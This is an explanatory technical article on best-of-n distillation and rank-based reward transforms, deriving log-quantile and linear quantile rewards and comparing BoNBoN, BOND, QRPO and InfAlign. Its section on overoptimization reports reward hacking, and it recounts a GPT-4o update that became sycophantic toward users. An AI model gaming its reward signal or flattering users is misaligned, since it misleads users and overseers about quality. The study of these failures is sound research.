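# Quantile and rank-based reward transforms in best-of-n distillation

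## Best-of-n sampling, its distillation, and the reward quantile

Best-of-n distillation fine-tunes a language model so that a single response from the new model follows the same distribution as the best of n responses from the old one, as judged by a separate scoring model. Developers apply it late in training, after the model has learned from large amounts of text and from example answers, to bring its answers closer to what people prefer. Training uses the score's rank instead of the score itself. The rank is the share of the old model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher.

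A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and running the model draws one response according to those probabilities. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, call such a rule for producing outputs a policy. The base policy is the model before a given round of training, and its responses serve as the standard of comparison.

The model that scores the responses is called the reward model. To build one, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt, ask people which they prefer, and fit a model that gives each response a score. The fit usually assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer response y₁ to response y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal scores are then equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores one point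 higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred.

### Best-of-n sampling and its cost

For each prompt, best-of-n sampling draws n responses independently from the base policy, scores each with a reward model, and returns the one with the highest score. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) traces the technique to work on summarization by Stiennon and colleagues in 2020. The language model needs no further training, so when users' preferences change, a developer only has to update the reward model, an advantage that *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) lists first. Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that related techniques are often used in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use more computation on each query.

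Best-of-n sampling generates n responses for every one that reaches the user. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an n-fold drop in throughput, which running the draws in parallel does not remove. The benefit grows much more slowly than the compute, and *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) starts from this trade-off. If one new base-policy response is added to the n already drawn, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to have the top score. The new response therefore beats the best of the n with probability 1/(n + 1), which gives best-of-n a win rate of n/(n + 1) against a single base-policy draw. The win rate is 80% with four draws and 94% with sixteen, so quadrupling the compute adds 14 percentage points.

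Distillation does the extra computation of best-of-n sampling once, during training, instead of repeating it for every input (Dai and Du, 2026, *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*). The most direct method runs best-of-n sampling over a large set of prompts and fine-tunes the model on the winning responses, with the same loss used to train on example answers. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and lists OpenAI's WebGPT, Anthropic's early helpful-and-harmless assistant and Meta's Llama 2 Chat as examples of its use.

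With unlimited data, fine-tuning on winners would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly, but with realistic amounts it works poorly. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, saw only marginal improvement over the base policy, and Amini and colleagues could not reach a good balance between high reward and closeness to the base policy this way. One reason is that each prompt requires n samples but yields only one training example. The n − 1 losers go unused, although they also carry information about what the reward model scores highly.

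### KL divergence and the usual objective

"Closeness to the base policy" has a standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the base policy gives response y, and π(y) for the probability under the policy in training. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses y drawn from π.

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies give every response the same probability and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If a new policy never gives the lower-scoring half of the base policy's responses and doubles the probability of each of the others, every response it produces is twice as likely as under the base policy, and the divergence is log 2, about 0.69 nats. The order of the two policies matters because the log ratio is averaged over responses drawn from the first one.

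For best-of-n sampling the divergence from the base policy has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n. It is exact when no two responses tie and no response comes up twice, and an upper bound otherwise. Gui and colleagues, who treat it as very nearly exact for real language models, set it beside the win rate:

| Draws per prompt (n) | Win rate against one base-policy draw | KL divergence from the base policy |
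|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 0.19 nats |
| 4 | 80% | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 94% | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 98% | 3.17 nats |

They also proved that best-of-n's win rate is less than one percentage point below the highest possible for any policy with the same KL divergence. The gap is largest at n = 2. This result is a reason to use best-of-n as a training target, beyond its record in practice.

The usual way to train against a reward model puts the divergence into the objective as a cost. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

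(average of r(y) over responses from π) − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where the KL weight β is the price, in reward, of each nat of movement away from the base policy. Developers include the penalty so that the model keeps its general abilities and does not drift to odd responses that happen to score well.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

the base probability times the exponential of the reward over β, with a constant Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one substitution. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β[log π*(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z], and putting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is at its best, zero, only when π equals π*.

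If one response scores one point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's is exp(1/β) times what it was under the base policy. At β = 0.5 that factor is about 7.4, and a two-point lead squares it. The solution approaches the base policy as β grows and concentrates all its probability on the highest-scoring response as β approaches zero.

Computing Z for a language model is infeasible because it sums over every possible string, so training approaches π* in small steps. A policy-gradient algorithm samples a response from the current policy and computes its reward minus β times the log-ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the base policy. It then subtracts a baseline, such as the average of this quantity over other responses in the batch, and raises the response's probability if the result is positive or lowers it if negative. The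 reward enters only as a number attached to each sampled response, so a developer can replace it with a different number without changing the rest of the algorithm.

### Where score and quality part

Exponentiating a reward model's score is risky because every reward model is wrong on some responses. Such a model learns from a limited set of comparisons and only approximates human judgement. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but the quality it should measure does not. Overoptimization is the stage at which raising the score further lowers quality. Both are instances of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

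Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by replacing human judges with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters. They treated its scores, called "gold" scores, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. Finally, they optimized against the proxies, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score.

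With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed a parabola, a·d − b·d², where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls below the starting policy's score once d exceeds a/b. The three authors chose this form using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats) and found that it still held at n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data gave better gold scores.

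Independent noise in the score can explain part of the gap between proxy and gold. Suppose that a score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing for a high score then selects equally for quality and noise, so only half of any gain in score is real. Quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise had a different distribution or some other failure was at work. One candidate is widely spread noise with a few very large errors.

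The KL penalty offers limited protection against an inaccurate scorer. Dai and Du point out that a higher β keeps the target closer to the base policy, which limits how far training can exploit the scorer's errors. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning runs, however, the penalty acted like early stopping and did not measurably raise the gold score a policy reached at a given KL divergence. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds more widely, β determines how far a policy moves along the curve of gold score against KL divergence, while the reward sets the curve's shape.

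How far a policy can usefully be optimized depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This rule fitted their measurements with an R² of 97% to 99%. Doubling the KL divergence at which the gain levels off would thus take about the square of the original number of comparisons.

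Problems of this kind also occur in released products. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that the company released on April 25, 2025. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later because the model had become noticeably more eager to please, even validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the update had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. OpenAI also said the added signal was often useful, and it may well have been useful as a measure.

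### The reward quantile

The reward quantile replaces a score with a standing among the base policy's responses. For a response y to a given prompt, it is the probability that a fresh base-policy response to that prompt scores no higher than y:

q(y) = P[r(y′) ≤ r(y)], with y′ drawn from the base policy.

Take a prompt to which the base policy has exactly five responses, each with probability one fifth.

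| Response | Score from the reward model | Reward quantile |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.6 |
| D | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| E | 9 | 1.0 |

C has a quantile of 0.6 because three of the five responses, A, B and C itself, score no higher than C. E is a reward outlier. It scores 7.5 points above D, while the other four scores span 1.5 points, but the quantile step from D to E is 0.2, the same as from A to B. E still has the top quantile, and the table does not show whether it is an excellent answer or one that the reward model scored wrongly.

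The average quantile of a policy's responses is the policy's win rate against the base policy, if ties count as wins. In the example, the base policy averages 0.6 against itself rather than 0.5 because both draws are the same response in one comparison out of five. Amini and colleagues count only responses that score strictly lower, which would give A to E the values 0 to 0.8. For a real language model, the two conventions give nearly the same values because any particular long response is very unlikely to come up twice.

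Gui and colleagues argue for using win rate rather than average score as the goal. People's choices between pairs of responses show which response is better but not by how much, so they determine the true reward only up to an order-preserving transformation. Such a transformation changes the average score but not the win rate.

Computing a response's exact quantile would require the scores of all the base policy's responses. In practice, training estimates it by drawing k reference samples from the base policy for each prompt and taking the fraction that score no higher than the response. The number k affects the precision of this estimate and can be chosen independently of n, the number of draws in the best-of-n sampling that the trained policy should imitate.

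### Three groups in 2024

Three groups introduced the method within about two months. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch at the University of Chicago released BoNBoN in June 2024. In July, Sessa and colleagues at Google DeepMind released BOND, and Amini and colleagues at ETH Zürich released variational best-of-n. Each group wrote down the probability that best-of-n sampling gives to a response and then trained a policy toward that distribution, but they used different losses.

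BoNBoN trains on both the best and the worst of the n responses. One part of its loss is ordinary fine-tuning on the best response. The other part uses the log-ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's. The paper proves that, under the best-of-n distribution, this log-ratio exceeds its base-policy value by (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) on average, which equals 1 at n = 2, and this part of the loss trains the policy to match this average difference. The loss depends only on the order of the scores and requires no quantile estimates.

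The ETH group minimizes KL(π‖best-of-n), which averages over the policy's own responses. Up to a correction for repeated responses, this is the usual KL-regularized objective with the logarithm of the quantile as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). The DeepMind group derived the same reward but minimizes a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions. Minimizing KL(best-of-n‖π) amounts to fine-tuning on winners and pushes the policy to cover everything best-of-n sampling might return, while minimizing KL(π‖best-of-n) pushes it to concentrate on the most likely of those responses.

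BOND can also run in rounds. The best of two draws from a best-of-2 policy is the best of four original draws, so repeated distillation with n = 2 reaches large values of n without large batches of samples. Three perfect rounds would amount to best-of-8, and ten to best-of-1,024. Each round uses a more recent policy as its base, so the responses that define the quantile change during training. Google DeepMind used the resulting algorithm, J-BOND, on its open Gemma 1.1 models, among others.

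Sessa and colleagues conjectured that the log-quantile reward is more robust to reward hacking than standard training on raw scores, because it depends only on rank and penalizes bad responses more strongly than it encourages good ones. Their comparison with standard training does not test this conjecture, because it plots the reward model's own score against KL divergence, and a policy that exploited the reward model's errors would also score well. Amini and colleagues made a weaker claim, writing that the objective "may be less sensitive to outliers" and to the scale of rewards, because it uses only the ranking of the scores.

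## Why matching best-of-n amounts to rewarding the log of the quantile

Best-of-n sampling picks its winner by rank, so the chance that a given response wins depends only on how the base policy's other responses rank against it. As before, q(y) is the share of base-policy responses that score no higher than y. Let s(y) be the share that score lower. If no two different responses have the same score, then q(y) − s(y) = π₀(y), the probability of y under the base policy.

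### The chance of winning

The winner of n draws scores no higher than y only if every draw scores no higher than y. The draws are independent, so this happens with probability q(y)ⁿ. By the same reasoning, the winner scores strictly lower than y with probability s(y)ⁿ. Subtracting the second probability from the first leaves the cases in which the winner is y:

πₙ(y) = q(y)ⁿ − s(y)ⁿ,

where πₙ is the best-of-n distribution. For the five responses A to E, each with probability one fifth under the base policy, four draws give these chances:

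| Response | q (no higher) | s (strictly lower) | q⁴ | s⁴ | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0.16% |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0256 | 0.0016 | 2.4% |
| C | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1296 | 0.0256 | 10.4% |
| D | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4096 | 0.1296 | 28.0% |
| E | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4096 | 59.0% |

A wins only if all four draws are A. E wins if at least one draw is E, which has probability 1 − 0.8⁴ ≈ 59.0%. E's score of 9 doesn't affect this probability, which would be the same with a score of 1.6.

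The two groups that trained on quantiles published this distribution in different forms. Amini and colleagues sort the cases by how many times y comes up. The probability that y comes up exactly i times, with every other draw scoring strictly lower, is C(n, i) · s(y)ⁿ⁻ⁱ · π₀(y)ⁱ, where C(n, i) counts the ways to choose i draws out of n. Their Proposition 1 adds these terms for i from 1 to n. For response D with four draws, the terms are 17.28%, 8.64%, 1.92% and 0.16%, which total 28.0%. Starting the sum at i = 0 would add the term sⁿ and, by the binomial theorem, give (s + π₀)ⁿ, which is qⁿ. The sum in the proposition therefore equals qⁿ − sⁿ.

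Sessa and colleagues sort the cases by the position at which y first comes up. If that is position i, the i − 1 earlier draws score strictly lower than y and the n − i later draws score no higher, which has probability sⁱ⁻¹ · π₀ · qⁿ⁻ⁱ. For D the four terms are 10.24%, 7.68%, 5.76% and 4.32%, and they too add up to 28.0%. (One line of the published proof has the exponent n − i − 1 on the last factor. The next line has the correct n − i.) Taking out the common factors gives their Theorem 1:

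πₙ(y) = π₀(y) · q(y)ⁿ⁻¹ · [1 + s/q + (s/q)² + … + (s/q)ⁿ⁻¹].

Since q − s = π₀, this equals qⁿ − sⁿ by the identity aⁿ − bⁿ = (a − b)(aⁿ⁻¹ + aⁿ⁻²b + … + bⁿ⁻¹), with a = q and b = s. The longer form is useful because it separates out, as factors, the base probability, a power of the quantile, and a correction in square brackets that always lies between 1 and n.

Both derivations assume that scores never tie. When scores do tie, both groups break the tie with a fixed order, such as alphabetical order, before computing ranks.

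### When no response comes up twice

The correction in square brackets accounts for the chance that the same response comes up more than once. A real response several hundred tokens long has a tiny probability, so s and q are almost equal and each of the n terms in the bracket is close to 1, except for responses at the very bottom of the ranking. The formula then becomes

πₙ(y) ≈ π₀(y) · n · q(y)ⁿ⁻¹.

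The equivalence is exact, and the argument simpler, for a continuous base policy, one in which no single response has a positive probability. The quantiles of its responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, since a tenth of the responses fall in the lowest tenth of the ranking, and so on. The best of n draws has a quantile of at most u when all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ. The derivative of uⁿ is n·uⁿ⁻¹, so best-of-n sampling multiplies the likelihood of a response at quantile u by n·uⁿ⁻¹.

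With n = 4, this factor is 4 for the top response, 0.5 for the median one and 0.004 for a response at quantile 0.1. It equals 1 at u = n^(−1/(n−1)), which is 0.63 for n = 4 and 0.83 for n = 16. Best-of-n makes responses above that quantile more likely and those below it less likely.

The five-response example is far from continuous, so the approximate formula would give E a probability of 80%, and the five probabilities would add up to 144%. The correction lowers E's probability to 59.0%.

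The win rates and KL divergences quoted earlier for best-of-n follow from the factor n·uⁿ⁻¹. The winner's mean quantile is the integral of u · n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1, which is n/(n + 1).

For the KL divergence, the log-ratio of the two probabilities at quantile u is log n + (n − 1) log u, and what remains is to average log u over winners. If u is the winner's quantile, uⁿ spreads evenly between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of such a number is −1. So log u averages −1/n, and

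KL(πₙ‖π₀) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

In the five-response example, best-of-4 has a divergence of 0.607 nats, slightly below the formula's 0.636, because four draws from only five responses often include repeats.

### The reward for which best-of-n is optimal

The policy that maximizes average reward minus β times the KL divergence is π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Best-of-n sampling gives π₀(y) · n · q(y)ⁿ⁻¹. The two expressions match if the reward is the logarithm of the quantile and β is 1/(n − 1):

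exp(log q(y) / β) = exp((n − 1) log q(y)) = q(y)ⁿ⁻¹.

The constant Z is the average of uⁿ⁻¹ over uniformly distributed u, which is 1/n, so dividing by it gives the missing factor n. A single draw from a policy trained to the optimum on the log-quantile reward with β = 1/(n − 1) therefore has the same distribution as the best of n. Amini and colleagues point out that best-of-n is not in general the optimal policy when the reward is the raw score.

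Under this correspondence, n sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-4 corresponds to β = 1/3, best-of-11 to 0.1 and best-of-16 to 0.067. The value of n does not have to be a whole number, and raising it does not increase the number of samples needed for training.

For a policy whose responses repeat, Sessa and colleagues make the match exact by adding a second term to the reward, 1/(n − 1) times the logarithm of the bracket in Theorem 1. This term lies between 0 and log n/(n − 1), which is 0.46 for n = 4 and 0.18 for n = 16. In the five-response example with n = 4, leaving it out lowers E's probability from 59.0% to 55.6% and raises C's from 10.4% to 12.0%. For a real language model, the term is nearly the same for almost every response, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy. Sessa and colleagues observed that the correction did not play a significant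 role, and they trained without it.

Amini and colleagues simplify differently. They keep only the first term of their sum, in which y comes up once, and drop its factor n. What remains is a lower bound on their objective:

(n − 1) · (average of log s(y) over responses from π) − KL(π‖π₀).

This has the same form as before, with the strictly lower share s in place of q. In the five-response example, its optimum gives E a probability of 64%, which is too high, whereas the version with q gives E too low a probability. The version with s also gives A zero probability, because s(A) = 0 and log 0 is minus infinity. Neither error matters much when each individual response has a low probability. In Amini and colleagues' experiments on steering a small model toward positive film reviews, models trained on the bound and on the full objective performed almost identically.

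Training on the log-quantile reward requires no new algorithm. Sessa and colleagues show that the gradient of KL(π‖πₙ) is −(n − 1) times the ordinary policy gradient for this reward and this β, so minimizing the divergence from the best-of-n distribution moves the policy in the same direction as maximizing the KL-regularized reward.

One passage in the BOND paper conflicts with this derivation. Where the paper explains how to estimate the gradient, it sets the training reward equal to the estimated quantile, without the logarithm. This line appears in both the 2024 preprint by Sessa and colleagues and the version published at ICLR 2025. The published version does use the logarithm in the definition of the reward, the description of the J-BOND algorithm and the appendix that derives J-BOND's reward. Only the logarithm follows from Theorem 1. The summarization experiments come directly after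 the inconsistent line, and the paper does not state which reward they used.

### What the logarithm does

The log-quantile reward is 0 for the top response, −0.11 at quantile 0.9, −0.69 at the median, −2.30 at quantile 0.1 and −4.61 at quantile 0.01. Each doubling of the quantile adds log 2, or about 0.69, so moving from quantile 0.01 to 0.02 raises the reward as much as moving from the median to the top.

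The log shape comes from how best-of-n sampling works. A response at quantile q wins if each of the other n − 1 draws scores no higher, which has probability qⁿ⁻¹. Halving the quantile therefore makes a win 2ⁿ⁻¹ times less likely, whether the quantile falls from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.02 to 0.01. With n = 4, the factor is 8.

The effect on training is easiest to calculate for the first updates, when the policy still equals the base policy and the KL penalty is zero. The average log-quantile reward is then −1. A policy-gradient algorithm that subtracts this average gives the best possible response a signal of +1 and a response at quantile 0.01 a signal of −3.6, so the worst response in a hundred moves the policy much more than the best.

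The logarithm also causes a practical problem when every reference sample scores higher than the response. The estimated quantile is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity, so an implementation must substitute a finite value.

### The linear quantile reward and the win rate

Using the quantile itself as the reward avoids this problem, since the reward then lies between 0 and 1. Because a policy's average quantile is its win rate, training on the linear quantile reward maximizes

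(win rate against the base policy) − β · KL(π‖π₀).

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, prove this for a version of the quantile that counts a tie as half a win, which they call the calibrated reward. In the five-response example, it runs from 0.1 for A to 0.9 for E, and the base policy's responses average 0.5. By their account, when users receive a single ordinary draw from the model, their framework reduces to the objective of IPO, a preference-training method that Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023.

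The linear quantile reward thus yields the highest win rate a policy can have at any given KL divergence. Best-of-n has a slightly lower win rate at the same KL divergence.

For a continuous base policy, the solution to the linear problem also has a simple formula. A response at quantile u becomes more or less likely by the factor exp(u/β)/Z, and Z is the average of exp(u/β) over evenly spread u:

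Z = ∫₀¹ exp(u/β) du = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) built a training method, QRPO, on this constant because Z is normally unknown. With raw scores, Z is the average of exp(r/β) over base-policy responses, and rare high scores dominate that average. For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 0.1, they calculate that a usable estimate would need about 10⁴⁰ samples. Other methods usually avoid the problem by training on pairs of responses to the same prompt, because subtracting one response's equation from the other's cancels Z. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a widely used method that needs no separate reward model, works this way.

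Since the quantile has a known distribution, QRPO needs no pairs. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives, for each single response,

β · log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = q(y) − β log Z.

QRPO takes responses from any source, computes the right-hand side for each, and trains the model to minimize the squared difference between the left-hand side and that value. The method uses β of 0.1 or less, where the −1 in Z is negligible, and the code drops it.

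The term β log Z acts as a threshold. Starting from the base policy, training makes a response more likely if its quantile is above the threshold and less likely if it is below. Matrenok and colleagues give thresholds of about 0.77 for β = 0.1, 0.95 for β = 0.01 and 0.99 for β = 0.001. In one run at β = 0.1 on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, the preferred answers had an average quantile of about 0.91 and the rejected ones about 0.45. As expected from the threshold, training made the preferred answers more likely than under the base policy and the rejected ones less likely.

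QRPO can also learn from a numerical score instead of a comparison. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of test cases a program passed, it raised the average pass rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 20.9% to 32.7%. DPO, trained on the same rewards turned into preferences, reached 30.2%. QRPO's lead is modest, since the reported uncertainties of the two results are 1.0 and 1.4 points.

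### Linear against logarithmic

The two rewards have different optima at the same β. At β = 0.1, the log-quantile reward gives best-of-11, with a mean quantile of 11/12, or 0.917, while the linear quantile reward gives a mean quantile of 0.900. The table uses the formulas above for a continuous base policy and includes best-of-9 because it is the closest match to the linear optimum.

| | Linear quantile, β = 0.1 | Log-quantile, β = 0.1 (best-of-11) | Best-of-9 |
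|---|---|---|---|
| Mean quantile (win rate) | 0.900 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| KL divergence from the base policy | 1.30 nats | 1.49 nats | 1.31 nats |
| Responses below the base policy's median | 0.67% | 0.05% | 0.20% |
| Responses in the base policy's lowest tenth | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

The log-quantile reward has a higher win rate because it moves the policy further from the base policy. With β lowered to 0.083, the linear reward also gives a KL divergence of 1.49 nats, and its win rate is then about 0.03 percentage points higher than that of best-of-11, a difference too small to detect in practice.

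The lower tail differs more. Even compared with best-of-9, which has the same win rate, the linear optimum gives responses below the base policy's median about three times as often. The choice of reward matters little for the average response, but a developer who cares about rare bad responses has a reason to prefer the logarithm, provided that the reward model recognizes those responses as bad and training comes close to the optimum.

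Matrenok and colleagues treat the optimum of the linear reward as approximately best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, which would be best-of-11 here. This is right near the top of the ranking, because log u is close to u − 1 when u is close to 1, and subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change the optimum. As u decreases from 1, log u falls faster than u − 1, so the log reward moves more probability to high-ranked responses. Measured by win rate, the linear optimum corresponds to n = 1/β − 1.

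The gap closes as β shrinks. At β = 0.01, the mean quantile is 0.9900 for the linear reward and 0.9902 for best-of-101. Matrenok and colleagues allow the reward to be any function f of the quantile, with the constant Z equal to the integral of exp(f(t)/β) from 0 to 1. They report that the optimal policy does not depend on the choice of f once β is small enough, provided f is strictly increasing and finite at t = 1, as the logarithm is.

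Intuitively, a policy with a small β gives almost only responses near the top, so the steepness of f there matters much more than its shape lower down. For instance, the reward 2u has the same optimum at β as the reward u has at β/2. Two transforms therefore give nearly the same policy at the same small β only if they are equally steep at u = 1, as u and log u are. For other pairs, a developer has to adjust β.

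Objectives with the same optimum can also give different results, because training rarely reaches the optimum. In preliminary experiments, Matrenok and colleagues found that QRPO performed slightly worse with the log of the quantile than with the plain quantile, which they attribute to how each transform affects training. QRPO fits the log-ratio by regression, so this result may not carry over to BOND, which uses policy-gradient training.

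### Choosing a transform for the way a model will run

Both rewards are meant for a model that gives each user a single draw. If a product will run best-of-n sampling on top of the trained model, a different transform is better. Balashankar and colleagues measure success by the trained policy's win rate against the base policy when both use the same decoding procedure. They prove that, for any decoding procedure, the KL-regularized optimum of some transformed reward maximizes this win rate minus β times the KL divergence.

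In their characterization, a response's reward is the rate at which the win rate after decoding changes when the policy gives that response slightly more probability. With a single draw, this rate is the response's quantile, which gives the linear quantile reward. For other decoding procedures, the rate depends on the optimal policy, which in turn depends on the reward, so one has to solve for both together. Doing so directly is infeasible for a real language model.

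In practice, the developer first calibrates the reward model by replacing each score with its quantile among base-policy responses to the same prompt. The developer then applies a transform Φ, chosen to suit the decoding procedure, to the quantile and runs ordinary KL-regularized training on the transformed reward. Training with Φ(u) = u maximizes the plain win rate, and training with Φ(u) = log u performs best-of-n distillation.

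Calibration lets a developer find the best transform Φ by numerical integration, without training anything. For a continuous base policy, calibrated scores are always uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the decoding procedure depends only on ranks, the win rate and the KL divergence depend only on Φ, β and the procedure, not on the language model or reward model.

For best-of-n decoding with N draws, Balashankar and colleagues derive the condition

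Φ(u) = −N² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)ᴺ⁻¹ · vᴺ⁻¹ dv,

where F(v) is the probability that the trained policy gives a response at or below quantile v. Since F depends on Φ, they start from a guess and alternate between the two until neither changes. With N = 1 the formula gives u − 1, which is the linear quantile reward up to a constant.

When β is very large, the policy barely moves and F(v) stays close to v. For a larger N, such as 4, Φ(u) is then (16/7) · u⁷, again up to a constant, so the difference in reward between the bottom and the median is less than 1% of the difference between the bottom and the top. Best-of-4 decoding will discard most weak responses anyway, so training gains little by making them rarer and concentrates on the best ones. The logarithm, by contrast, mainly penalizes the weakest responses.

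The same derivation covers the worst of N draws, which matters for safety. An attacker can repeat a forbidden request until the model gives a harmful answer, so the lowest-scoring of N responses determines whether the attack succeeds. The condition becomes

Φ(u) = −N² ∫ᵤ¹ (1 − F(v))ᴺ⁻¹ · (1 − v)ᴺ⁻¹ dv.

With N = 4 and a very large β, this gives −(16/7) · (1 − u)⁷. Nearly all the variation in reward is among the worst responses, and any response above the median gets almost the maximum. The logarithm also emphasizes differences among the worst responses. In the calculations of Balashankar and colleagues, it gave a better trade-off between worst-of-n win rate and KL divergence than the linear reward, but both did worse than the transform derived for worst-of-n.

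Simple exponential functions were almost as good as the exact derived transforms: exp(10u) for best-of-4 decoding, −exp(−5u) for worst-of-2, and −exp(−10u) for worst-of-4.

Balashankar and colleagues then trained a Google PaLM 2 model with the exponential transforms, using 100 reference samples per prompt for calibration. They compared it with existing methods, including BOND, BoNBoN and IPO. Its best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher than those of the best existing method on a helpful dialogue dataset and up to 8% higher on summarization. Its worst-of-n win rates were up to 5% higher on a dataset of dialogue about harmful requests. With the linear transform and a single draw, their method had a better trade-off between win rate and KL divergence than the existing methods on the two dialogue datasets and matched them on summarization.

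A larger PaLM 2 model, trained on the same kinds of preference data, judged all these comparisons. It agreed with human preferences on about 77% of pairs, so a few percent more wins is weaker evidence here than it would be with human judges. As the calculations had predicted, exp(5u) did better than exp(10u) for best-of-2 decoding and worse for best-of-4. Both transforms did better than the competing methods at N = 2, 4 and 32.

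## What invariance to rescaling the reward model covers

The quantile depends on the reward model only through the order in which it ranks responses. Adding a constant to the scores, multiplying them by a positive number, or applying any other strictly increasing function, such as the logistic function σ, therefore changes neither the quantiles nor anything that training computes from them.

### The proof and two extensions

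Let m be a strictly increasing function. Then m(a) ≤ m(b) exactly when a ≤ b, so a base-policy response y′ scores no higher than y after the change exactly when it did before:

P[m(r(y′)) ≤ m(r(y))] = P[r(y′) ≤ r(y)] = q(y).

The same argument with a strict inequality shows that s(y), the share of responses scoring lower than y, does not change. With an equality, it covers the version of the quantile that counts a tie as half a win, for which Balashankar and colleagues prove the result. The best-of-n distribution qⁿ − sⁿ, the log-quantile reward, the linear quantile reward and any other transform Φ(q) depend on the scores only through these shares. Since the KL penalty involves only the two policies, the whole training target stays the same, whatever the distribution of the scores.

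The function must be strictly increasing, because one that is flat over some range, such as a cap on high scores, creates ties. Capping the scores of the five responses A to E at 1.5 gives D and E the same score and raises D's quantile from 0.8 to 1. Rounding can also create ties, since σ(9) and σ(12) both round to exactly 1 in 16-bit floating-point arithmetic.

A quantile compares only responses to the same prompt, so the rescaling may also differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could score one prompt's responses on a scale of 1 to 10 and the next prompt's on a logarithmic scale, and the target would not change.

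The estimated quantile is also invariant. With k reference samples, the estimate is a count of comparisons divided by k. Rescaling doesn't change the result of any comparison, so the estimate is identical for any given set of reference samples, not just on average. J-BOND's reward is invariant too, because it depends only on whether a response scores below both of two reference samples.

### Offsets, scales and the units of β

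Preference data do not determine the overall level of a prompt's scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the fit depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of one prompt's scores does not change the fit. One prompt's responses may score between −3 and −1 and another's between 2 and 4 even if both sets are equally good.

Such an offset does not change the optimum of raw-reward training either, because the constant cancels against Z, but it can add noise. J-BOND draws one response per prompt from the policy in training, and Sessa and colleagues suggest using the average over the other responses in the batch as the baseline. With raw scores, that baseline would be too low for some prompts and too high for others, so training would raise or lower a response's probability partly because of its prompt. Rank-based rewards avoid this at the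 start of training, when their average is the same for every prompt.

A difference in scale changes the raw-reward optimum. Multiplying one prompt's scores by 3 has the same effect as dividing β by 3 for that prompt alone. If the base policy's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation d, the optimal policy's scores have the same standard deviation and a mean higher by d²/β, and its KL divergence from the base policy is d²/(2β²). At β = 1, the KL divergence is 0.5 nats for a prompt with d = 1 and 4.5 nats for a prompt with d = 3. The corresponding win rates against the base policy are 76% and 98%. Under the log-quantile reward with n = 4, both prompts have a KL divergence of 0.64 nats and a win rate of 80%.

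Real reward models do vary in this way. Balashankar and colleagues used a reward model trained on a dataset of helpful dialogue to score 100 base-policy responses to each of ten random test prompts, then plotted each score against its rank. If the scores were already quantiles, the points would lie on a straight diagonal line. For most prompts they were far from it, by an amount that differed between prompts. They call this miscalibration, but the term refers to how the scores are distributed, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly can still be badly miscalibrated. Ten prompts and one reward model are a small sample.

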